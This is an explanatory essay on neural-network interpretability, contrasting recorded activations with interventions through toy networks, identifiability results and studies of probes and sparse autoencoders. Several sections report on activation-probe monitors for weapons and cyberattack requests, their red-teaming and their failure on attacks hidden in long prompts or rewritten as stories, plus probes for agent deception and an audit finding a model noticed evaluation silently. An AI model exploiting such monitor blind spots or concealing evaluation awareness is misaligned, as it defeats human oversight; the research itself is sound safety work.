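# What intervening on a neural network reveals that observing it cannot

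## Reading activations, editing them, and what it means to identify something

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple cut-offs. Programmers write the outline of this calculation, and an automatic training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until the outputs are good. A large network has billions of weights, and nobody can tell from a list of them how the trained network does its job. Interpretability is the research field that tries to find out.

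Researchers can run a neural network on ordinary inputs and record the numbers it computes along the way, which doesn't disturb the computation. They can also change an input or a number in the middle of the calculation, let the rest run, and watch the output. Such edits are closer to an experiment, but they can put the network in conditions that never arise in use. The two methods sometimes give different answers about the same network, and researchers disagree about which facts each can settle.

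### A network small enough to work by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Between input and output sits one layer, meaning a group of numbers that the program computes at the same stage. This layer has three units:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- h₃ = max(0, x₁)

The output is y = h₁ − 2h₂ + 0·h₃. The multipliers, together with the −1 inside h₂, are the weights. The numbers that h₁, h₂ and h₃ come to on one particular input are the activations. With four possible inputs there are four rows to record:

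| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Anything an analyst computes from such a table, without editing anything in the network, is observational evidence. Analysts often train a probe, a small second model that learns to predict some property from the recorded activations. Here, a probe can predict x₁ perfectly by copying h₃, even though h₃ has no effect on the output because its outgoing weight is 0.

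An intervention, or edit, changes something on purpose and lets the rest of the computation run as usual. The crudest kind is an ablation, which removes a unit's contribution. On the input (1, 1), the network normally outputs 0. Holding h₂ at zero changes the output to 2, and holding it at 0.25, its average over the four inputs, changes the output to 1.5. Both results show that h₂ matters on this input, but the size of the effect depends on the replacement value, and the unedited network never outputs 2 or 1.5 on any of the four inputs. Ablating h₃ doesn't change the output on any of them.

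Activation patching takes the replacement value from a run on another input. Keep (1, 1) as the run under edit and use (1, 0), whose output is 1, as the donor. Copying h₁ alone gives 1 − 2 = −1. Copying h₂ alone gives 2 − 0 = 2. Only copying both gives 1, the donor's output. Researchers often boil such a test down to one number. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, takes a "clean" run and a "corrupted" run and scores a patch by how much of the gap between them it closes:

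recovery = (patched output − corrupted output) / (clean output − corrupted output)

with anything below 0 or above 1 cut back to those limits. If (1, 0) is the clean run and (1, 1) the corrupted one, h₂ scores a perfect 1 and h₁ scores 0. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that h₂ carries the whole difference between the two runs, when in fact the patch overshot and the donor's output needs both units.

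Another method, input perturbation, changes the input without directly editing anything inside the network. Changing the input from (1, 0) to (1, 1) lowers the output from 1 to 0 and raises both h₁ and h₂. No change of input can alter h₂ while keeping h₁ fixed, so this method cannot separate their contributions.

That limit has an advantage, because an edited input always produces activations that can occur together, while editing activations directly may not. Ablating h₂ on (1, 1) leaves h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, a combination that no input can produce, not even an unusual one such as (0.7, 1.3). Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, calls the set of states that some input can produce the neural manifold, and warns that setting activations to zero moves the network off it. An off-distribution edit puts the network into a state that ordinary inputs do not produce. Not every activation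 edit is off-distribution. Setting h₃ to zero on (1, 0), for example, gives exactly the hidden state that (0, 1) produces.

### The network as a causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others, plus a statement of what comes in from outside. The equations above already are one. The inputs come from outside (the technical word is exogenous), and the rules fix h₁, h₂, h₃ and y once the inputs are there. Larger networks differ only in the number of rules. In a plain layered network, as Bleher writes it out, each layer multiplies the previous layer's activations by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies the cut-off:

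a⁽ˡ⁾ = σ(W⁽ˡ⁾ a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾)

where a⁽ˡ⁾ is the list of activations in layer l, W⁽ˡ⁾ the weights, b⁽ˡ⁾ the constants and σ the cut-off. Asiaee stresses that no extra randomness enters along the way, so that an input and an edit together determine every later number. The wiring diagram of the program thus doubles as the diagram of causes, a point that *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, makes in so many words.

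Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define a hard intervention as replacing a variable's rule with a constant while leaving every other rule unchanged. The ablation above is usually written do(h₂ = 0). In a similar toy case from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), a network that computes a true-or-false function receives the input [0, 1] and outputs −1.2, which counts as "false". Its first hidden unit has the value −0.34 on that input. Setting the unit to 1.34 changes the output to 0.48, which counts as "true".

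*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the causal model as the network together with a distribution of inputs, not the network alone. The choice of inputs, such as arithmetic prompts or factual questions, determines which behaviour is under study. The same weights with a different input distribution therefore form a different causal model, with different typical activations and average effects.

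### What is left to find out

Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and manipulate the small parts of a neural network with perfect precision, unlike those of the weather, a brain or an economy. They add that, in an obvious sense, people already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, since its weights and rules account for everything it does. An epidemiologist, by contrast, can rarely experiment and has to guess which variables cause which.

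They lack an account that is both short and true. "It outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1" is such an account of the small network, and "h₂ detects that both inputs are on" is a true statement about one part. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubt that large networks allow anything comparable. They observe that three rules are enough to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe, while nobody knows a compact set of rules for judging a position in Go. At the time, networks that sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a standard test collection, could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not make sense of even the compressed versions. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) replies that nothing guarantees a satisfying description, but that it seems reasonable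 to expect one shorter than the full list of weights and activity values. Most interpretability research needs only that expectation to hold.

Bleher adds a reason why experiments alone do not fill the gap. Changing neurons one at a time and recording what responds downstream mostly recovers the wiring diagram, which the analyst already had. The interesting claims are about what groups of parts do and represent, and these can be wrong even when every weight is known.

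### Support, equivalence class, identifiability

Three terms from statistics make it possible to say when the evidence settles such a claim.

The *support* is the set of activations that ordinary inputs can produce. If the four inputs in the table are the ordinary ones, the small network's support is the four hidden states listed there. The natural distribution also includes how often each state occurs. The support is usually smaller than Bleher's manifold, which also contains activations from inputs that are possible but not ordinary. For example, the input (0.5, 0) gives the hidden state (0.5, 0, 0.5), which is reachable but not in the table.

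An *equivalence class* is the set of explanations that the available evidence cannot tell apart. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, gives the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. You can't tell them apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but you can with a magnet. Similarly, suppose an analyst has the table but not the output weights, and wants the rule that leads from the hidden layer to y. The rules h₁ − 2h₂ and h₁(2 − h₁) both fit all four rows, although the second doesn't use h₂. More recordings from these inputs can't distinguish the two rules. Holding h₂ at zero on the input (1, 1) can, because the first rule then predicts 2 and the second predicts 0.

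A quantity is *identifiable* when the evidence and the assumptions together leave only one answer. If the analyst assumes that y is a weighted sum of the three activations plus a constant, the four rows fix the weights at 1, −2 and 0 and the constant at 0, so no edit is needed. If curved rules are also allowed, the same four rows no longer determine whether h₂ affects y. In the formal definition in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, different values of the unknown must lead to different distributions of what one can observe. When this condition fails, the evidence and assumptions support only a range of values. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, call all the values that fit the same observations the identified set, and they prove that for a broad class of candidate rules, recordings do not determine the effect of an edit.

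Circuit explanations have the same problem. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that supposedly carries out a behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two units, A and B, each copy a single bit X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. There are four candidate circuits: neither unit, A alone, B alone, or both. A candidate passes the test if setting the units outside it to zero leaves the network's outputs unchanged. A alone, B alone and the pair all pass. Preferring smaller circuits rules out the pair but can't decide between A and B, because they are interchangeable.

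Better-chosen edits do distinguish these circuits. If A is forced to 1 while X is 0, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only B predicts 0, so that circuit is ruled out. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit that contains only A, which leaves the circuit that contains both. The original test also edited the network, through ablation, but those edits were not enough to give a unique answer. From this the paper concludes that identifiability is a property of a task and not of a network alone, where a task consists of the questions asked, the explanations admitted as candidates and the measure of error. As long as some candidate has zero error on every question, adding questions can shrink the equivalence class but never enlarge it.

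### What each level of access yields

The tests an analyst can run on a network depend on the access its owner allows. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels: black-box (send inputs and see outputs), grey-box (see some of the internals) and white-box (see and change all of them). The table applies these labels to the small network.

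| What the analyst has | What it yields here | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on given inputs | The inputs and outputs of whichever rows are in the log | Below black-box |
| Outputs on chosen inputs | y for any input, including unusual ones: (3, 0) gives −1 | Black-box |
| Recorded activations | h₁, h₂ and h₃ on those inputs | Grey-box |
| Weights and gradients | The equations themselves; the slope of y in h₂, which is −2 | White-box |
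| Edits | y after setting h₂ to any value on any input | White-box |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the levels are cumulative, though it classifies full activations as white-box access. The levels also do not correspond to the difference between observing and intervening. A black-box user who rewrites a prompt is intervening on the input. Charnock and colleagues place fine-tuning (training the model further on one's own data) at the grey-box level, so an outsider may be able to change weights without seeing them.

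Gradients blur the line between reading activations and editing them. A gradient is the slope of the output with respect to some earlier number, and a single backward run through the network computes the slopes for all activations without changing the forward run. A slope of −2 in h₂ means that a small increase in h₂ would lower the output by twice as much, which is information that recordings lack. Guo and colleagues therefore describe gradients as closing this gap for an analyst who has the model. But slopes are local, so they can be wrong about large edits. On (1, 1) the output has slope −1 in each input, so the gradient predicts that switching both inputs off will raise the output by 2. The true change is 0, because h₂ stops affecting the output halfway.

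Someone who has the weights and can run the program can work out every other row of the table. For that person, an edit reveals a consequence that would be hopeless to find by inspection, but it adds no fact that the weights did not already determine. The same edit would be new evidence to an outsider who has only recordings.

Most outsiders have had much less access than that. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* described third parties' grey-box and white-box access to leading companies' systems as highly limited. Some companies have since begun to give outsiders more access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

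### Association, intervention, counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three kinds. Association is about what goes together in the data. Intervention is about what happens when someone changes a variable. A counterfactual is about what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different. Evidence for one kind does not by itself answer a question of a later kind. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with refusal, in which a chatbot declines a harmful request.

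An analyst records a model's activations on a set of prompts, notes which prompts the model refused, and finds that a probe can predict refusal from the activations in some layer. That means p(y | h) differs from p(y), where h is the activations and y is refusal. This supports the claim that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or even that the model represents refusal there. A different concept in an earlier layer might cause both the activations and the refusal, which would produce the same recordings.

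The analyst then overwrites the activations with other values and compares the resulting refusal rate, p(y | do(h = h̃)), with the ordinary rate. If the rate changes, intervening at this point has a causal effect on refusal under the conditions tested, which a probe alone could not have shown. This doesn't establish that the analyst has found the only refusal mechanism, since other parts of the network might also produce refusals, and the effect may not hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around the model's refusals).

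The counterfactual version of the question is what change in the activations would have made the model refuse a single prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded. A good answer applies only to that one pass through the network, and extending it to other prompts requires further assumptions.

Researchers do not always distinguish these in their writing. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their methods support. They are especially wary of counterfactual claims, most of which they consider reworded interventional claims. The standard way to compute a counterfactual has three steps: work out the outside conditions that produced the observed case, make the change, and run the model forward with those conditions held fixed. They argue that patching performs only the second step.

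This objection seems too strict for a single pass through a deterministic network. The input is the only outside condition, and the analyst knows it, so rerunning the small network on (1, 1) with h₂ set to zero shows what the output would have been on that run. The objection is stronger when the claim is about a concept such as harmfulness, which is not one of the network's own variables, because someone must first specify how the concept relates to the activations.

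It also matters when the output is text. A language model computes a score for every possible next word or word fragment, and the program around it then usually draws one at random, so the output depends on the draw as well as the input. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) write the draw as a fixed rule that adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each score and picks the highest total. To find out how a given sentence would have read under an edited model, they infer random numbers that fit the original sentence and reuse them to generate text with the edit in place. Sampling afresh from the edited model would only show what it tends to write. Using this method, they found that edits aimed at one trait, such as gender, also changed unrelated continuations.

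The Gumbel rule is an assumption. Other ways of modeling the draw give the same probabilities under every intervention but imply different counterfactual sentences, so experiments that measure how often each text appears cannot show which is right. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice by citing its simplicity and long use in models of human decision-making.

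## The case that observation can be enough

A company that wants to catch harmful requests may never need to answer the second and third kinds of question. It wants to know whether the activations on a new prompt predict that the prompt is harmful. This question is about ordinary runs of the network, so the company can answer it with recordings of such runs.

### Questions that are only about prediction

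Suppose an analyst trains a probe and then counts its mistakes on held-out data, meaning examples that played no part in the training. This estimates

error = P(probe(h) ≠ y)

where h is the activations and y the true label, both following the natural distribution. Recordings identify this number without any assumption about how the network works. The only uncertainty left comes from the size of the sample. If 1,000 randomly chosen held-out examples give an error of 5%, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points.

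In the small network, the probe that copies h₃ works perfectly as an alarm for when x₁ is 1, even though the output doesn't depend on h₃.

Defenders of observation can also argue that a monitor has to work on a network's ordinary activations, because a deployed network runs unedited. Recordings contain those activations, whereas an edit gives information about an altered network.

Recording a model's activations also leaves its computation unchanged. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes software for running probes on live language models, separates "asynchronous" probes, which only observe, from "inline" ones, which can stop the model's output. Observation also takes little extra computation, because the model computes its activations anyway and only the probe is added. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) put the added computation at about 377,000 arithmetic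 operations per token (a word or word fragment) for a probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model. A separate small language model would need about 8 billion.

### Probes on live traffic

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built a system to detect attempts to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5, computing a score from a weighted sum of the model's activations. When the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, which is a language model, reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The team ran the system in the background on real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. It needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier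 design in which a language model read every exchange. Testers spent roughly 1,700 hours attacking the system and found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

Those figures are for the probe and the second classifier together. A similar probe used alone on Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of the attacks in a set of some 7,000 recorded exchanges, almost matching the separate language model.

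In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. By that measure, the chosen probe scored 2.64%, against 2.04% for the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same job, and the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Using the probe and sending only the uncertain cases, about 8%, to Flash gave a lower error than either alone, though the error bars are wide. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of a reviewing model and an investigating agent.

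Probe studies usually report AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many positives when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a study of deception by AI agents, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that raised false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs. At 1% it caught only 18.9%. The probe used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed a record of what a Gemini model had done. It could predict the label without any access to the network that produced the behaviour, which is fine for a monitor but doesn't explain how Gemini came to deceive.

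Hardware differences seem to be a minor worry. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested 768 probes at different numerical precisions and batch sizes and found them stable. However, two to nine times as many individual verdicts changed as one would infer from the accuracy figures.

Changes in the inputs are a much bigger problem, because a held-out test measures a probe's error only on the distribution it samples. In the Gemini tests, a linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. The chosen probe takes the highest score from any window of ten tokens. It missed only 3% of the long attacks, even though its training data contained only short prompts, but it missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*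 (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), probes trained on synthetic conversations generalised well to varied real ones.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports an extreme case in which two probes for whether a statement is true were both perfect on held-out examples from a setting where the model complied. When both were tested on the same trials from another setting, one had an AUROC of 0.080, which means it ranked nearly everything backwards, and the other had 0.986. The compliant recordings could not distinguish the two probes. But this kind of failure could be fixed without intervening on the network. Probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts reached 1.000 at the final layer, where probes trained only on compliant ones scored near zero. A defender of observation can fairly reply that when recordings are too narrow, researchers can record a wider range of contexts.

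### Controls that make a probe result credible

A probe used as a monitor needs only a low error rate. Researchers often also want to draw conclusions about the network, and then a high score has more than one possible explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives the standard interpretation: high accuracy indicates that the activations contain the information, while low accuracy may mean either that they don't or that the probe is too simple to extract it. Even the inference from high accuracy needs some care.

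One rival explanation is that the visible text already reveals the answer. To test this, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) compares three monitors: one uses only the visible text, one uses only activations, and one uses both. If the third is no better than the first, the activations have added nothing. The Anthropic system offers some evidence that they can add something. Its probe's scores agreed less with a separate language model's scores than two separate language models' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a language model worked best.

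A probe may also succeed because it has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. They tested whether the activations of ELMo, an early language model, encode parts of speech such as noun and verb. As a control, they randomly assigned every word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always be tag 17. Since nothing about language predicts such a tag, a probe can get it right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one.

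| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real tags, but results on the random tags show that the large probe is good at memorising, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units made the probe more selective, as did training on fewer sentences or penalising large weights. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular remedy at the time, did not. The control can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The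 first layer may be more accurate only because a probe can identify the word more easily from it.

Researchers still disagree about how far to limit a probe. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) sets out both sides. A classifier has to make its categories separable by a weighted sum in its last layer, which favours linear probes there. Earlier layers don't have to do this, and since networks are nonlinear, they may well store some properties nonlinearly. But the results of a very expressive probe end up reflecting the probe's own abilities instead of the network's. The paper's extreme example is a language model trained to write captions from the output of a fixed image network. The language model could be called a probe, but nobody would credit its grammar to the image network.

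*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task hardly resembles language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best solution is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the message needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorise the labels needs a longer message, and nobody has to tune the probe's size by hand.

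The argument matters less where simple probes do as well as complex ones. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared linear and nonlinear probes on 12 combinations of model and data set, and their AUROCs never differed by more than 0.01.

Researchers now tailor control tasks to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a patch made with a given hidden state will succeed. States from early in the model's written reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well only by detecting position. One control gives every state at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama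 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were detecting something besides position.

### Comparison with randomised networks

Control tasks change the labels and keep the network, but one can instead keep the labels and replace the network with one that has random weights and has learned nothing. Such a network is the equivalent of the dead salmon in the 2009 study that gave *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* its title. Researchers put the salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "significant" responses with the standard analysis of the day.

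The test works as follows. Run the whole analysis on the trained network and note the score, T_obs. Replace the weights with random ones, repeat the analysis, and do this B times. Then

p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least T_obs) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty are enough to get below the usual 0.05.

Méloux and co-authors tried this first on sentiment. They took 1,000 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations of BERT (a language model from 2018) over each sentence, and trained a linear probe at every layer to tell positive from negative. Every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer's result was distinguishable from those of 100 random reinitialisations of the same network. A random network's activations still carry scrambled information about the input words, and words such as "awful"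 are strong predictors of the label. The trained network's lead did grow in the later layers, and 1,000 sentences is a modest sample, so the result doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. But it does mean that beating random guessing was not evidence that BERT had learned something about sentiment.

The part-of-speech test used 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, the only ones that beat the random networks, and their margin over those networks was much smaller than their margin over a simple baseline. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech. Much of it is already in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual tokens at the network's input, and random layers preserve it.

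The geography test separates these two sources. To find out whether Pythia-160m, a small language model, encodes where places are, the researchers trained probes to predict latitude and longitude from its activations on place names. This time they kept the learned embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. Probes on the embeddings alone reached an R² (the share of the variation that the probe accounts for) of about 0.45, which dropped to about 0.38 after all the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the end of the network. So the model's later layers do add something to its representation of geography, but a good part of that representation is already in the embeddings.

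Comparing a trained network with a random one doesn't have to matter for monitoring. If a BERT with random weights detected sentiment well enough, it would be a good sentiment detector, though counting words might work as well. The comparison matters for claims that training built the structure a probe found. It requires no edits to a running computation and no view about causes. However, it can't show that the trained network uses what the probe finds, and the results of such edits sometimes conflict with probe results on that point.

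### Recovering variables without labels

In all these cases, someone chose the property in advance and supplied labels. A more ambitious goal is to discover which variables the network represents from recorded activations alone.

Without further assumptions, it is impossible to recover the hidden factors behind data by observing the data alone. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) assume that hidden factors z, such as the position and colour of an object, produce the data x. They prove that for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many one-to-one transformations f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, while every component of f(z) depends on every component of z. The data could equally well have come from z or from f(z), and a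 method that separates the components of one mixes those of the other.

The simplest case has two independent factors that both follow the standard bell curve. Define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Then u₁ and u₂ are also independent and also follow the standard bell curve, so the recordings give no reason to prefer one pair over the other. For factors with other distributions, one can stretch each into a bell curve, rotate in the same way and undo the stretching. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that infinite data would not help.

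Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without the true factors. They leave open that the project could succeed, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit. The theorem shows only that a method has to assume such structure.

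Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, work out what follows from one such assumption. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each item will correspond to one concept, though nothing guarantees this. The *shift* version instead rewrites the difference between the activations for two texts. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in three respects and agree in two, and the method doesn't need labels showing which respects differ.

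Their argument runs in two stages. Suppose first that the activations are a linear function of the concepts, z = Ac (z now stands for activations and c for concepts). Concepts that stay the same within a pair cancel, which leaves

δz = A_V δc_V

where V is the set of concepts that ever change within a pair and δ marks a difference. Suppose also that different changes in these concepts always produce different changes in the activations, which requires at least as many activations as changing concepts, and that the observed changes span every direction. A method that reconstructs δz perfectly then recovers δc_V up to an invertible linear mixture. The rotation above is such a mixture, so this is not yet enough.

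The second stage uses sparsity. Suppose there are two concepts, and each pair of texts changes only one of them. In the true coordinates, a change looks like (a, 0) or (0, b), which has one non-zero number. In the rotated coordinates, (a, 0) becomes (a/√2, a/√2), which has two. A limit of one non-zero number per pair on average therefore rules out the rotation. The concepts can still be listed in a different order, and each can be measured on a different scale. If both concepts always changed together, by unrelated amounts, both coordinate systems would need two non-zero numbers for practically every pair, and sparsity could not distinguish them.

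In general, for each concept k, the pairs in which k stays fixed must together change all the other concepts. With three concepts, this holds even if every pair changes two of them, provided that all three combinations occur. The changes must also vary continuously in size, but the concepts may be correlated.

Tests on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, measured the correlation between the dimensions the shift autoencoder recovered and the true concept labels, with 1 as a perfect match. The shift autoencoder scored about 0.9 on simple constructed word pairs. It kept that score when the concepts were correlated, while GemmaScope, a public collection of ordinary sparse autoencoders, fell to 0.58. On established data sets of real text, the shift autoencoder scored between 0.62 and 0.82. Its lowest score was on refusal, where GemmaScope reached 0.61, so the guarantee made almost no difference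 there. Linear probes with access to the labels reached 0.90 on refusal and 1.00 on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter the user, where the shift autoencoder scored 0.71.

### Checking the assumptions in a language model

The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true, and recordings can only partly test them. One assumption is that concepts vary separately. Joshi and colleagues, in their paper on causal claims, give the example of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together. The method then recovers something that is neither sentiment nor topic. The analyst can't tell from those texts whether the two can vary separately, because that would take a text in which one changes and the other doesn't. Someone who already suspects the problem can find such texts, but an analyst can't know which texts to look for when nobody has thought of the concepts.

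Linearity is partly testable. If the assumptions hold, the differences between activations span exactly as many dimensions as there are changing concepts, and an analyst can count those dimensions. But a good fit doesn't confirm linearity. If a model arranged the days of the week around a circle, that one concept would span two dimensions and look like two concepts. Many interpretability claims are about middle layers, but Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues worked at the last layer, where they note that theory best supports linearity.

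The proof also assumes that the number of changing concepts is known and sets the sparsity limit to the true average number of changes per pair. Nobody knows either figure for ordinary text. In the experiments with language models, the autoencoder had as many dimensions as the activations. Making it wider than the number of concepts lowered the recovery score substantially. Adding the recovered directions to activations still steered them towards the intended concept, and did so more accurately than before. Computing the recovery score also requires labels, so an analyst can check only the concepts they have labels for.

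Methods that use no labels can be useful without any guarantee. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to turn an activation into a written description and another to rebuild the activation from that description. The training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so it doesn't directly encourage descriptions that are faithful or even readable. Yet in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions pointed to cases in which the model registered that it was under evaluation without mentioning this in its output. The auditors checked the descriptions with other methods, including varying the prompts.

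## The case that only intervention shows what a network uses

Researchers who insist on intervention can accept that a probe makes a good monitor. They object to concluding from recordings alone that a network *uses* some of its activations to produce its output, because even infinitely many error-free recordings can leave that question completely open.

### Two units that never differ

Suppose a network has one input x, which is 0 or 1 in ordinary use, and two hidden units that both copy it, so that h₁ = h₂ = x. An analyst can record the activations and the output but doesn't know which of three rules produces the output.

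| Output rule | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 1, after setting h₁ to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = h₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y = h₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| y = (h₁ + h₂)/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The three networks produce identical recordings, so any analysis of the recordings alone, including probes and sparse autoencoders, gives the same result for all three. But setting h₁ to 0 while x is 1 produces a different output in each network.

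Any rule of the form y = (1 − t)h₁ + t·h₂ also matches the recordings, whatever number t is. After the edit, such a rule outputs t, so the recordings don't confine the answer even to a range. If the analyst assumes that neither weight is negative, the answer must lie between 0 and 1. Assuming only that the output is a weighted sum doesn't narrow the answer, because h₁ and h₂ never vary separately in the recordings. The same assumption was enough to settle the weights of the three-unit network that detects whether exactly one input is on, because that network's units did vary separately across the four inputs.

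Recording a wider range of inputs doesn't help either. It fixed the deception probes that had failed outside their training context, but h₁ and h₂ are equal for every input, including 0.3 and −7.

### The general result

Guo and colleagues prove that this can happen in any layer. Let H be the list of activations on a random ordinary prompt, and let F be the function that the rest of the network applies to it, so that the output is F(H). An edit adds some list of numbers Δ(H) to the activations. Its effect to first order, meaning the effect that the slopes predict, is

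α(Δ) = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

Here ∇F lists the slopes of the output in each activation, the dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and sums the results, and E averages over prompts. V is the set of directions in which ordinary activations differ, that is, all combinations of the differences x − x′ between two points of the support. The average edit, E[Δ(H)], is written ū.

Their Proposition 1 shows that if ū does not lie in V, the recordings are compatible with every real value of α(Δ), so they don't determine even its sign. The same is true of the full effect of the edit, as long as that effect has a finite average.

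The proof is short. Pick a point x₁ in the support and a direction ζ at right angles to everything in V, and define

F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

For any ordinary x, the difference x − x₁ lies in V, so the added term is zero and F_ζ gives the same output as F. But the slopes of F_ζ differ from those of F by ζ everywhere, and this changes the effect of the edit by ū · ζ. Unless ū lies in V, we can choose ζ to make that change any number.

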